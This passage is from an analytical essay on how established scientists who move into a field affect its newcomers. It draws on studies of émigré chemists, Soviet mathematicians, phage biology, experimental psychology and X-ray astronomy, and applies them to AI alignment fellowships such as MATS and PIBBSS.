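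Other features of alignment could make it harder to enter. Its leading researchers are a close-knit group, and some of the most important experiments need unreleased models and expensive computing. Azoulay and colleagues expect that insiders will tend to take over from a departing leader where research depends on costly, specialised equipment. A professor with a good idea about how advanced models deceive people may need an AI company's permission to test it, whoever leads the company's safety team. In that case, lack of access to models would do more to keep outsiders away than anyone's reputation.

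Keeping some outsiders away might help a young field. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that it could let researchers build on shared assumptions, and that the prospect of leading a field could encourage people to take the risk of starting one. They therefore draw no policy conclusions from their results. This argument is strongest when the founders' assumptions are roughly right. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) describes how a maturing field can settle on a narrow set of methods because each success encourages more work of the same kind. If alignment research narrowed this way too early, its researchers could agree with one another and replicate each other's results while working on the wrong problem.

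Funders could test whether leading scientists deter outsiders by studying leaders who move to other work instead of leaders who die. For each research agenda a leader leaves, funders could count the outsiders who publish on it for the first time in the years before and after the move, and compare the change with similar agendas whose leaders stayed. But leaders often move on because an agenda has stalled, which would also put outsiders off and could hide any effect of the leader's departure.

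## What happens when many established scientists arrive at once

Azoulay and colleagues studied what happens when a leading scientist disappears from a field. The opposite happened twice in the twentieth century, when political events sent many established scientists to the United States within a few years. Jewish chemists fled Nazi Germany after 1933, and mathematicians left the Soviet Union when it collapsed in the early 1990s. Both groups had chosen their specialities long before anyone expected them to move, so economists can treat their arrival as a natural experiment.

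These scientists moved to a new country but kept their subject. They were not full converts and faced no pivot penalty, so their careers provide little evidence about how a convert will perform. The two episodes are better evidence about incumbents and people deciding whether to enter the field.

### Chemists who fled Germany

In April 1933 the German government ordered the dismissal of civil servants "not of Aryan descent", including university professors. In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (2013; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014), Moser, Voena and Waldinger traced all 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities. By 1941, 93 had lost their posts, and 26 of those went on to work in the United States.

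The economists sorted American patents by the Patent Office's technology classes, such as electrolysis. Academic chemists from Germany or Austria held patents in 166 classes between 1920 and 1970. Émigrés held at least one patent in 60 of these, and the economists compared those 60 with the other 106. They counted patents by US inventors in each class, leaving out the émigrés' own.

US inventors' patents in the émigrés' classes rose from 149 a year before 1933 to 287 a year afterwards, while those in the comparison classes rose from 218 to 249. The émigrés' classes therefore gained 108 more patents a year. Adjusting for foreign patenting, the age of each technology and agreements between firms to pool patents reduces the difference to 75, or 31% of the comparison average.

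The émigrés may have ended up in classes that were about to grow anyway. To check, Moser and colleagues predicted the émigrés' fields from the pre-1933 patents of dismissed chemists, including those who later settled elsewhere. These chemists had not chosen their fields with the American market in mind. This method gives a rise of 71%, but the margin of error is wide, from about 23% to 118%.

The growth came from people patenting in a class for the first time. Each year, the émigrés' classes attracted 58 more of these newcomers than the comparison classes, a rise of 35%, and 44 of the 58 had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Among 210,410 people who had patented in these classes before 1933, those who worked mainly in the émigrés' fields became no more likely to patent afterwards, and by some estimates slightly less likely.

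A first patent isn't always the start of a career, since a professor with twenty years of publications but no patents would count as new. First-time patentees also made up about 71% of entrants to the comparison classes, close to the three-quarters in the émigrés' fields. The émigrés' fields seem to have attracted more of the usual kinds of people, but it is unknown how many were newcomers and how many had switched from other fields.

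Some entrants worked directly with the émigrés, and 47 inventors shared a patent with one of them. These inventors had 8 patents before 1933 and 568 afterwards, mostly in the émigrés' fields. Another 154 people shared a patent with one of the 47 and obtained 1,529 patents after 1933. Moser and colleagues conclude that the émigré professors trained younger scientists, who then trained others.

Collaborators account for less than 2% of the rise. Both circles together produced about 55 patents a year. An extra 75 patents in each of 60 classes comes to 4,500 a year, or about 3,000 after allowing for patents that fall into several classes.

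The rest is hard to credit to 26 professors. Moser and colleagues suggest that the professors were the visible part of a larger migration, and they found 34 younger chemists who also moved to the United States and patented in much the same fields. Wartime demand may also have favoured some of these fields. When the economists allowed for each class's trend from before 1933, the estimates for many individual years were no longer distinguishable from chance. These problems make the size of the effect less certain than its direction.

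### Mathematicians after the Soviet collapse

Soviet mathematicians worked for decades with little contact with the West. In 1936 a press campaign accused the mathematician Nikolai Luzin of saving his best results for foreign journals, and after that his colleagues published almost entirely at home. Soviet and American mathematicians developed different strengths. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics.

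Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, counted 336 Soviet mathematicians who settled in the United States. They equaled only 1.1% of the number already active there, but they had published far more than the average American mathematician. Some American mathematicians benefited at once. Persi Diaconis, then at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when a Soviet visitor told him that mathematicians in the Soviet Union had done a lot of work on such questions.

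Borjas and Doran measured how closely the mix of fields in each American's earlier papers correlated with how Soviet papers were spread across 63 fields. After 1992, Americans whose work matched perfectly published 0.13 fewer papers a year than those whose work was unrelated. Over 17 years, that adds up to 2.2 papers, about a third of the average American's output. But few Americans were close to a perfect match. The average correlation among thesis advisers was 0.09, so the typical loss was much smaller.

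The number of hit papers fell by about 15% among the quarter of mathematicians with the most overlap. Those who wrote papers with an émigré avoided the fall but did not produce more hits than before.

Early-career mathematicians suffered most. In the first ten years of a career, a perfect match between a mathematician's research and Soviet research roughly tripled the rate at which people stopped publishing, but it had no clear effect on more senior mathematicians. Younger mathematicians, but not older ones, were also about 10 percentage points more likely to change institution if their department later hired an émigré. Those who left such departments typically went to institutions that published about 90% fewer papers. Some departments may have hired an émigré because a young colleague had already failed to get tenure, so the émigrés may not have caused all of these moves.

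The number of jobs hardly changed. Full-time faculty with doctorates in PhD-granting mathematics departments rose from 6,008 to 6,147 between 1990 and 1994, but fell slightly in the strongest departments. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in American mathematics, and all of them refused.

To estimate the effect on total output, Borjas and Doran used each mathematician's publication record up to 1991 to predict how many papers the Americans would have published each year from 1992 to 1999 without the influx.

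| Group | Predicted papers a year | Actual papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Americans with the most overlap | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Americans in the middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Americans with the least overlap | 901 | 1,253 |
| All Americans active before the collapse | 9,482 | 8,875 |
| The same Americans plus the émigrés | 9,482 | 9,245 |

The émigrés' 371 papers a year offset most of the Americans' shortfall, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. A second method, covering the years to 2008, gave a small gain that could also be due to chance.

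This total leaves out newcomers who began their careers after the collapse, and they may have produced much of the growth in chemistry. Evidence on students partly fills the gap. Doctoral students of émigrés published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students, though the émigrés may have attracted better students. But only about 3% of students had an émigré adviser. Students whose American advisers worked in Soviet-heavy fields published less than before, and Borjas and Doran estimate that the net effect on students was negative.

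*Cognitive Mobility* (2015), a later and more direct study by Borjas and Doran, found that Americans moved out of the fields the émigrés entered, and that new mathematicians avoided those fields for two decades. Those who changed fields took longer to produce their next paper.

### Specialists, generalists and the speed of a field

The Soviet collapse also released decades of unfamiliar results, which could help people who never competed with an émigré for a job. In *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019) studied who could use these results. Their sample was mathematicians outside the Soviet Union who had published at least four papers in the 1980s. Specialists had published in only one of 33 subfields of theoretical mathematics. Generalists were the 10% whose work was spread most widely across subfields, more widely than an even split between two.

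After 1989, specialists' citation-weighted output fell by 22% relative to that of generalists in subfields that Soviet work hardly touched, and rose by about 43% in the subfields where the most Soviet work appeared. Specialists in these fast-moving subfields did 16% better than specialists elsewhere, while generalists did 37% worse than generalists elsewhere. Specialists there also gained co-authors. Teodoridis and colleagues argue that a specialist can absorb a sudden run of results and see which gaps they fill, but that when little is new, specialists use up the good combinations of ideas within their subject, and people who can borrow from other subjects have the advantage.

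The pattern also held in Japan, where almost no Soviet mathematicians settled, so competition for jobs can't be the whole explanation.

The gain for specialists seems to contradict Borjas and Doran, who found that Americans working in Soviet-heavy fields lost out. Requiring four earlier papers explains part of the difference, because it excludes many of the young and less productive mathematicians who were hit hardest. The specialists also gained mostly in citations. Their paper count rose by only 5% relative to specialists in slower subfields, which could be due to chance.

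If these results hold for alignment, people who already know its fast-moving parts well would have an advantage. In experiments on current models, this would favor machine learning researchers, including many converts, over someone who has worked across several sciences. The results are a less reliable guide to the unsettled questions, because Teodoridis and colleagues warn that specialists may lose their advantage in a scientific revolution, when a discovery undermines the methods they know best. The generalists in the study were also still mathematicians, and the areas of mathematics are much closer to each other than physics is to alignment.

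### Why chemistry grew and mathematics did not

Neither study found that incumbents gained from the arrivals. American inventors then moved into the émigré chemists' fields, but young mathematicians stayed away from the fields of the Soviet mathematicians.

In a simple model by Borjas and Doran, the effect of an influx of researchers depends on jobs. Output is *I*^φ × *K*^α × *L*^(1−α), where *L* is the number of researchers, *K* is what they need to work, such as jobs and computers, and *I* is the stock of ideas. The exponent φ measures how much everyone gains from a larger stock of ideas, and α measures how much output depends on *K*. If the number of researchers and the stock of ideas both rise by *m* per cent, the contribution of one more researcher changes by (φ − α)*m* per cent if *K* stays fixed, but by φ*m* per cent if *K* grows just as fast.

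For example, if φ is 0.1, α is 0.3 and *m* is 10%, each additional researcher contributes 2% less than before while the number of posts is fixed, and 1% more than before once posts catch up. The arrivals can therefore do harm or good, depending on whether funders create posts for them, and in mathematics funders mostly did not.

A field that receives most of the arriving scientists can remain crowded even after the number of posts has caught up. In the model, it falls behind other fields unless researchers gain more from new ideas in their own speciality than they lose by working on similar things.

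A chemist can patent a useful invention without holding one of a limited number of professorships, and the number of patents isn't capped. Journal space is limited, though, and Borjas and Doran found signs that this mattered. India received only eight émigrés, yet its mathematicians in Soviet-heavy fields lost almost as much output as the Americans did. Some of the loss probably came from competition for journal pages, or for the limited attention of leading mathematicians, who have to read new work before the field can build on it.

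Training alone can't explain the difference, since in both cases the arrivals helped the people who worked closely with them. Evidence from Germany also suggests that senior scientists matter most to their trainees. Earlier studies by Waldinger, which Moser and colleagues cite, found that the dismissals harmed the careers of doctoral students in mathematics but had no significant effect on the publications of professors who stayed. The Soviet émigrés' students did well too, but there were few of them, and they graduated into a job market with few openings.

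It is also not enough for arrivals to enter a field where the host country is weak. The chemists did this, and to a large extent the mathematicians did too.

### What this means for alignment

Established scientists who move into a field should add to its newcomers when they bring new jobs and train people, and displace them when the two groups compete for a fixed supply of jobs or resources. Alignment meets some of these conditions.

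Technical AI safety is growing 21% a year, so about every three weeks its staff increases by 1.1%, the share that the Soviet émigrés added to the number of mathematicians active in the United States. But the supply of beginners is growing faster than the number of posts. At 21% growth, a field of 600 gains roughly 130 technical posts a year, or 250 if the headcounts miss half the field, while training programmes expect around 2,000 fellows in 2026. Many fellows want other work, and departures open further posts, but competition for a first permanent job is probably severe, as it was for young mathematicians in 1992.

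Most converts to alignment would not compete with new graduates for jobs. The Soviet émigrés took university posts that young Americans might otherwise have held, whereas alignment has many beginners and few people who can lead a team. A professor hired to run a group competes with few graduates, though a software engineer or physicist hired as an ordinary researcher competes with all of them.

Where the money comes from matters as much as the job. Canada and Germany's funding for Bengio's LawZero is new money that came with an established scientist and pays for other people's posts, the kind of funding the mathematicians failed to get from the foundations. An established scientist who switches to safety on a salary from a fixed safety budget leaves less money for other posts and, at Anthropic's rates, takes the place of about two fellows.

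Access to the strongest models and to experienced researchers' time can't grow as quickly as posts, so both are more like mathematics professorships than patents. Alignment researchers can publish more easily than the mathematicians could, but they still compete for the same few readers.

Established scientists who switch to alignment could ease the shortage of supervisors, but probably not at first. The émigré chemists and mathematicians could teach what they already knew as soon as they arrived. A physicist new to alignment can show a student how to design an experiment, but needs someone else's help to judge whether it is relevant to the problem. Anthropic's residents who return to their old jobs after a few months will have used mentors' time that newcomers needed, and will have left before they could supervise anyone.

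## Who built three sciences when they were young

The émigré chemists and mathematicians joined sciences that already had departments, journals and agreed standards. Molecular biology in 1940, experimental psychology in 1875 and X-ray astronomy in 1962 had almost none of these, so they resemble alignment more closely. Scientists from other fields helped found all three, but they rarely supplied everything the new field needed.

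### A physicist looks for an easier organism

Max Delbrück, who did more than anyone to organise the group of biologists and physicists behind much of early molecular biology, took his doctorate in theoretical physics in 1930. His record in physics was respectable but uneven, and a funder looking for prizewinners would have passed him over. Hayes (1993), in *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, recounts that he gave up a thesis on exploding stars because the mathematics was beyond him. Later, as Lise Meitner's assistant in Berlin, he failed, like everyone else at the time, to see that her uranium experiments were splitting atoms.

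Niels Bohr drew Max Delbrück to biology. In quantum physics, light can be described as waves or as particles, but not as both at once. Bohr wondered whether biologists could likewise observe an organism as a living thing or as a collection of molecules, but never as both together. Delbrück hoped to find new laws of physics in living cells. In Berlin he began meeting the geneticist Nikolai Timoféeff-Ressovsky and a few others two or three times a week, for ten hours or more at a stretch. In 1935 they published a theory that the gene is an unusually stable molecule.

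The Rockefeller Foundation then paid for Delbrück's change of career. Warren Weaver, a mathematician who had run its natural sciences division since 1932, was directing grants to work that used physics and chemistry to study life. He called this work "molecular biology" in a 1938 report, when the field barely existed. In 1937 the foundation offered Delbrück a biology fellowship he hadn't applied for, and later extended it. When the war kept him from returning to Germany, the foundation advised him to take a junior post teaching physics at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, and paid half his salary so he could spend half his time on biology. Weaver's division also supported established scientists such as Linus Pauling, who studied proteins at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech).

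The foundation mostly gave Delbrück time. His most important paper came out in 1943, six years after his biology fellowship began. Anthropic's residency, by comparison, lasts six months at most. The foundation could also judge him on more than his physics, since he had already published on genetics.

Delbrück first attempted laboratory biology at Caltech, where he tried to learn fruit-fly genetics from Thomas Hunt Morgan's group, then the most famous in the subject. He found its specialised language too difficult to master in a reasonable time, as the pivot penalty would predict for someone switching into a mature specialty. Then he missed a seminar on bacteriophages, or phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and went to ask the speaker, Emory Ellis, about it. Ellis showed him that each virus leaves a visible clear spot on a layer of bacteria, so anyone can count viruses with simple equipment.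 Phages also multiply in about half an hour. Delbrück asked to join Ellis.

Biologists had supplied much of what Delbrück needed. The geneticist Hermann Muller had suggested phages as the simplest model for studying genes in 1922. Macfarlane Burnet and Martin Schlesinger had laid the foundations of phage research, and Burnet had largely anticipated one of the two main experiments that Ellis and Delbrück published in 1939. But Schlesinger died young, Burnet changed fields, and Ellis went back to studying tumours in mice after a year with Delbrück. None of them left students to carry on the work. Delbrück brought better mathematics and, unlike the others, kept working on phages.

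His best-known result came from working with Salvador Luria, a young Italian refugee with a medical degree who was studying phages in New York. They wanted to know why a few bacteria survive a phage that kills the rest. Contact with the phage might make a few of them resistant, or a few might already have mutated by chance. The only way to find resistant bacteria is to expose them to the phage, so a simple experiment can't show which explanation is right.

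Luria proposed growing many separate cultures, each from a few cells, and comparing the numbers of survivors. If contact causes resistance, every cell has the same small chance of surviving, and the counts should vary only through random sampling, with a variance about equal to the mean. If mutation causes it, the number of survivors depends on when the mutation occurs. A mutant that appears ten divisions before the test leaves 2¹⁰, or 1,024, resistant descendants, while one that appears at the very end leaves only itself. Most cultures will then have few survivors, and an occasional one will have a great many.

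Luria wrote to Delbrück, who sent back a complete mathematical theory two weeks later. The experiments clearly showed mutation, and the paper gave the first real evidence that bacteria inherit through genes, as larger organisms do. Luria, who was near the start of his career, contributed the biological idea, and Delbrück, who had moved into biology from physics, contributed the mathematics.

### From two collaborators to a trained generation

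Delbrück had no biology students at Vanderbilt and found only one recruit there. According to Mullins (1972), in *The development of a scientific specialty*, Delbrück realised in the early 1940s that ordinary teaching would not produce students soon enough to sustain the momentum of the early discoveries. So in 1945 he started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island whose director, Milislav Demerec, had switched from fruit flies to bacteria and phages. Applicants had to pass a test on elementary calculus and handling large numbers. Students ranged from young postdocs to Leo Szilard, already an eminent physicist.

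Hayes reports that at least 30 of the roughly 130 students in the first ten courses became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists. That is a high share for a summer course, but the students were presumably interested in the field already, and nobody followed a comparison group. The course ran every year for 26 years, and Maloy, in *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*, credits it and its successors with training generations of researchers.

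Until 1944 most laboratories used phages and bacteria they had isolated themselves, so nobody could compare results. Delbrück also persuaded his colleagues to concentrate on seven phages that all infect the same strain of bacteria, an agreement that became known as the phage treaty.

Mullins used the group to describe how a specialty forms. Harvey (2012), in *Social Research Glossary*, sets out the four stages:

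- **Paradigm group:** a few established scientists come to see a problem in the same way, though they may never have met.
- **Network:** pairs and trios collaborate and start to recruit one another.
- **Cluster:** students and colleagues gather around a leader at one or a few institutions, and think of themselves as a group.
- **Specialty:** institutions create regular training and posts, and the cluster disperses.

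By definition, established scientists make up the first stage, and students become important later. More than 40% of the phage group were physicists. Hayes adds that before 1953 about as many recruits came from the physical sciences as from biology. These figures don't show how many were established scientists who had changed fields, because a physics graduate starting a first research project in biology is a newcomer.

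Most of the earliest members did not stay. The course, the shared organisms and the annual meetings continued despite the high turnover, which makes it harder to credit the field's growth to a few great scientists.

Harvey objects to Mullins's account because the group got its name and membership list only in retrospect, when everyone knew it had mattered, and because Mullins never says clearly what its members believed. Harvey also thinks that a circle of physicists including Delbrück and Szilard deliberately set out in 1933–34 to take over this part of biology. Hayes's story of the missed seminar suggests that chance played a large part in the choice of phages, but the recruiting that followed was certainly deliberate.

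### What the phage group missed

In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues at the Rockefeller Institute in New York showed that DNA could transfer an inherited trait from one strain of a bacterium to another. Wyatt (1972), in *When does Information become Knowledge*, describes their paper as the generally accepted beginning of molecular biology. Avery was 66 and had studied that bacterium for decades, so by this account the field's first major result came from an established scientist late in his career.

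Delbrück and Luria knew about Avery's work before it was published, and had visited and admired him, but did not follow it up. Hayes partly excuses them because the effect looked like a peculiarity of one species and most scientists believed DNA was too simple to carry much information. But he thinks the main reason was that the evidence was biochemical. Luria later admitted that he and Delbrück had been "reacting negatively to biochemistry", probably without fully realising it. Eight years after Avery's paper, Alfred Hershey, a microbiologist and the third founder of the group, reached the same conclusion with Martha Chase, in an experiment that Hayes considers less rigorous than Avery's.

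James Watson, Luria's former doctoral student, and Francis Crick, a physicist who had moved into biology, found the structure of DNA in 1953. It needed no new laws of physics, so Delbrück's original hope of finding some had been mistaken. But that hope had brought many physicists into biology, especially after Erwin Schrödinger popularized it in *What Is Life?*. The mistake did little damage because experiments on phages gave clear answers quickly. A mistaken idea that attracted people to alignment could last longer, at least on questions about systems that don't exist yet.

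In 1968 a group of British experts wrote that molecular biology was based largely on the concepts of physics, chemistry and mathematics. Olby (1990) points out in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology* that they did not mention biology. The omission was unfair to Muller, Burnet, Ellis and Avery, whose work in biology contributed to the field.

### Physiologists in philosophy chairs

In experimental psychology, the converts contributed mainly by creating a place to train people. By the 1860s scientists in several countries were measuring sensation, and the German physicist Gustav Fechner had published a mathematical treatment of it. Ben-David and Collins (1966), in *Social factors in the origins of a new science*, asked why this work became a continuous science in Germany, while in France and Britain it depended on individuals, such as Francis Galton, who trained few successors.

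Ben-David and Collins's explanation is about careers. In Germany fairly young physiologists already held most of the chairs in their subject, so those behind them had poor prospects. Philosophy had more openings but less scientific standing. A physiologist who took a philosophy chair could keep that standing by using laboratory methods on philosophy's questions about the mind. They call this "role hybridisation", moving to a different kind of post while keeping the methods and standards of the old one. It requires paid academic careers in both subjects, easier competition in the new one, and higher standing in the old one. In their view only Germany met all three conditions.

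Wilhelm Wundt is their main example. He trained in medicine, worked as a physiologist, took a philosophy chair at Zurich in 1874 and moved to Leipzig the next year. He set up his laboratory there in 1879 and supervised more than a hundred doctorates in psychology. Americans who had studied with him founded their own laboratories at fast-growing universities back home, and psychology became a separate profession in the United States sooner than in Germany.

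Ben-David and Collins's account has weak points. Wundt had been writing about psychology since around 1860 and published most of his main textbook on it before he left physiology, so the philosophy chair can't have given him the idea, though it did give him students. The historian Dorothy Ross criticised their version of the history in 1967. They also compared only a handful of countries, so several other differences between those countries, such as the size of their university systems, could explain the result.

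The posts in experimental psychology outlasted Wundt's theories. Much of his laboratory work relied on trained observers' reports of their own experience. In 1913 the American psychologist John B. Watson urged the profession to drop the study of consciousness, and many of his colleagues did. That same year, more than a hundred philosophers in the German-speaking countries signed a petition against giving philosophy chairs to experimental psychologists, since the converts to psychology were taking posts that would otherwise have gone to philosophers.

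Early psychology is probably the most like alignment of the three fields, because its members also disagreed about what counted as evidence. Its history suggests that a scientist who joins from another field with mistaken ideas can still be worth having if their students get jobs of their own and can disagree with them.

### Did marginal scientists make X-ray astronomy?

X-ray astronomy needed rockets, because the atmosphere absorbs X-rays from space. Herbert Friedman's group at the US Naval Research Laboratory had studied the Sun's X-rays this way since 1949, but few astronomers expected to detect X-rays from other stars. If the Sun were as far away as the next nearest star, its X-rays would be more than 70 billion times fainter.

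Bruno Rossi, an eminent cosmic-ray physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought it worth looking anyway. He suggested the idea to a small company, American Science and Engineering, where Riccardo Giacconi, another cosmic-ray physicist, led the work. In June 1962 their rocket detected a powerful X-ray source in the constellation Scorpius. The US Air Force had paid for the flight to look for X-rays from the Moon.

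Rossi was 57 and Giacconi 30, much like the pairs of older and younger scientists that did well in Packalen and Bhattacharya's data on biomedicine. Rossi also fits Frickel and Gross's claim that new movements tend to start with high-status scholars, though he contributed the idea as well as his reputation.

Government money then turned one discovery into a field. Richard Hirsh's history, *Glimpsing an invisible universe*, has a chapter called "Migrants and money". Giacconi's group built Uhuru, a satellite launched in 1970 that catalogued more than 300 sources. Established astronomers supplied much of the explanation. They matched the Scorpius source to a visible star in 1966, and theorists worked out that many sources are pairs of stars in which gas from one falls onto the collapsed remains of the other.

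The case seems to support Kuhn's claim that people who are very young or very new to a field change it. Hirsh and the sociologist Thomas Gieryn tested a version of that claim on X-ray astronomers in *Marginality and Innovation in Science* (1983). They compared scientists who had made innovative contributions with the rest and found that "marginal" scientists were no more likely to innovate. They also complained that earlier writers had used "marginal" so loosely that it could fit almost anyone. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton and Roger Handberg published objections in 1984, with Simonton questioning whether the effect was "all that marginal". Gieryn and Hirsh replied to both.

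A young field has few innovators, so how one counts them matters a great deal. Suppose 12 of 20 innovators (60%) count as marginal, compared with 45% of everybody else. A real 15-point gap would matter, but if marginality made no difference, chance alone would still produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about a quarter of the time. A study of this size could also easily miss a real effect.

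A bigger problem with using newness as a sign of marginality is that everyone in X-ray astronomy was new to it in 1962. Newness therefore could not distinguish the innovators from their colleagues, even if it was the reason that physicists made the discovery and astronomers didn't. Testing that would require comparing the physicists who entered with the astronomers who could have entered but stayed away. Gieryn and Hirsh's result is better evidence about who does well inside a new field than about who starts one.

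| Field | First idea | Method | Jobs | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phage genetics | Muller, a geneticist, then Delbrück, a convert | Counting from Burnet and Ellis, mathematics from Delbrück | Rockefeller money, then posts in biology | Students and converts from physics and biology |
| Experimental psychology | Physicists and physiologists who studied the senses | Physiology | Existing chairs in philosophy, then new American posts | Mostly newcomers trained by the converts |
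| X-ray astronomy | Rossi, a convert | Cosmic-ray physics and rocket research | Military and space agencies | The physicists' groups, with established astronomers |

### Fields that never formed

People studied these three fields because they succeeded, which makes it hard to learn from them who should lead a new field. Suppose people have tried to start 100 new fields, converts led 80 of the attempts, and one attempt in ten succeeded regardless of who led it. Converts would then have led about eight of the ten successful fields. A historian who reads only about those ten will conclude that converts are good at founding sciences, even though they led more attempts and succeeded at the same rate as everyone else.

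Mullins himself thought that most groups of this kind have no effect on science, but the failures leave few records. In *Beyond Invisible Colleges*, a review of more than 300 studies of research communities, Chubin (1985) points out that a specialty has no natural boundary, so its apparent growth and leading members depend on which papers the analyst includes. He also reports a colleague's suspicion that a specialty may have already done its best work by the time anyone studies it.

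Delbrück later tried to build a second field, which allows a rare comparison. Around 1950 he decided that phage research was in good hands and turned to how organisms sense the world. He chose to build the new field around *Phycomyces*, a fungus whose stalks grow towards light. From the mid-1960s he held eight summer workshops at Cold Spring Harbor, each about two months long, which attracted more than 100 people. He was by then a professor at Caltech and, from 1969, a Nobel laureate, whereas in 1940 he had been an unknown physics instructor.

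The second field did much less well. According to Hayes, it produced interesting work but no major breakthrough in understanding how sensing works, though nobody had made one with any other organism either. No member of the phage group followed Delbrück into the field, and most of his recruits were physicists. Hayes reports the criticism that the group neglected the fungus's basic genetics and biochemistry in the early years and ended up with many models that had little experimental support.

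The fungus was also much harder to work with. Breeding experiments took months, while a phage completes its cycle in half an hour. The organism and the mix of recruits both changed, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. But the leader and his way of recruiting stayed largely the same, so neither they nor his fame can explain why phage research did so much better.

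## What alignment's recruiting programmes have produced

Alignment has programmes like Delbrück's summer course, and several publish accounts of their results. MATS mostly admits people early in their careers. PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, takes researchers trained in other sciences, and Refine looked for people with unusual ideas. OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have offered grants to academics who had never worked on alignment.

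### Beginners with mentors

MATS pairs each fellow with an alignment researcher for twelve weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London. For summer 2026 it offered a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 of computing and free housing. About three-quarters of fellows stay on for a funded extension of six to twelve months. In early 2026 MATS reported 446 fellows and more than 150 papers. It said about 80% of alumni were working in AI safety or security and about 10% had co-founded a safety start-up. By August the number of fellows had passed 527. MATS's call for the autumn round specifies that the percentages cover only alumni who finished before 2025, a much smaller group than all fellows.

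Most fellows are newcomers. In a survey of the first four rounds, 40% of respondents had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 40% a master's and 20% a doctorate.

Some of their work has mattered to the field. In 2023, five researchers led by Hoagy Cunningham published a paper through the programme on sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's tangled internal signals into parts that people can interpret. Interpretability researchers widely adopted the method. Nina Panickssery, a fellow in summer 2023, wrote a paper on steering a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its internal signals. It won an award at a leading language-technology conference in 2024.

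A few careers also suggest how long beginners need before they can lead others. Joseph Bloom, a fellow in winter 2023–24 with degrees in computational biology and statistics, was running the model transparency team at UK AISI by August 2026. Panickssery joined Anthropic and has since mentored several groups of fellows. Marius Hobbhahn, who did have a doctorate in machine learning, now runs Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and says it "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". MATS chose these people for its website, so their careers show how fast the best fellows can rise but not how fast fellows typically do. Still, two or three years is much less than a senior professor's training takes, which suggests that some newcomers can start to relieve the shortage of supervisors about as quickly as converts from other fields can.

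MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each round, so it can hardly grow without new mentors. Fellows may need less of a mentor's attention than this ratio implies. In the first survey, 82% of respondents called their peers the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. The least helpful mentors were generally those with little time or little mentoring experience.

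### What the 80% can and cannot show

The survey behind the early figures covered 72 people, 46% of the alumni of those first four rounds. According to MATS, 78% of the respondents were doing alignment research, but that includes 29% who were working independently, which can range from a well-funded project to a gap between jobs. One respondent had applied for safety posts for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful.

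People who left the field had less reason to answer the survey. The share still in alignment would be 36% if every non-respondent had left and 90% if all of them had stayed. The true share is presumably in the upper part of that range, but the survey alone is not enough to determine where.

An independent count produced a similar result. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships, 218 of them from MATS, and judged that about 80% were working in AI safety. Around 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. Some critics would count those as a loss because their work may make AI more capable.

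The two estimates share a bias, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Clay could find only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, at most about half of all alumni, and someone who has moved to a bank may drop it from their profile. The profiles also include some current participants. Clay had no formal definition of working in AI safety and says the figure came from "eyeballing it a bit". Two readers were surprised that it was so high.

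Adding up different programmes' successes also risks counting the same researcher more than once. Of the 647 people in the dataset, 139 had done at least one other fellowship, and 72 did another after the one for which they were included. Clay thought this inefficient, but a commenter reasonably replied that some people need six months to change careers and others need three.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows how many of these people would have entered the field anyway. Thomas Larsen, an early fellow who went on to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that the alternative to MATS was studying an abstract alignment theory alone. MATS may have made Larsen a better researcher, but it did not bring Larsen into the field. Of the survey respondents, 30% said they would have come without any stipend, which also suggests that they were already committed. When MATS asked about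 publications, 78% answered that theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Those answers cover a very wide range of likelihoods, and they came from grateful alumni.

The cost of each additional researcher depends heavily on how many fellows would have entered the field without help. A hundred fellows cost $2.7 million in stipends and computing, before housing, staff and mentors' time. If 80 of them end up in the field and 30 would have done so anyway, each additional researcher costs $54,000. If 60 would have done so anyway, the cost rises to $135,000, about what Anthropic pays one resident for four months. Neither figure includes the improvement in fellows who would have entered the field regardless, which may be most of what MATS does.

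A second survey, in the third quarter of 2025, asked 123 alumni how the programme had helped. The most common answer was better research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). MATS concludes that connections and credentials matter more than skill, which holds if the last three answers are added together. To the extent that a fellowship mainly certifies people, its alumni's jobs are weak evidence of how much more research the field gets, because another candidate might have filled the same post.

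In the same survey, alumni who had finished longer ago were more likely to have published. Of the 43 respondents whose last round was one of the older ones, 79% had published something since and 47% had a paper at a top conference. Of the 33 from the most recent rounds, who had barely finished, 36% had published something and 18% had a paper at a top conference. MATS treats these figures as upper bounds, since successful alumni were more likely to reply.

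Averages may also be the wrong measure of these programmes. In comments on its summer 2023 round, MATS said it was plausible that the top one to five fellows account for most of the impact. If so, a programme that kept 60% of its alumni in the field and produced two more alumni as influential as Hobbhahn would have more impact than one that kept 90%.

### Researchers from other sciences

PIBBSS started in 2022 to bring in people who study intelligent behaviour in nature and society. It pairs them with alignment mentors for about three months. The first 20 fellows included roughly five philosophers, four neuroscientists or cognitive scientists, four people from physics and the study of complex systems, and three biologists. Most had graduate-level research experience, so many of them fall between newcomers and converts. A doctoral student in neuroscience, for example, has some record in another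 field, but not an established one.

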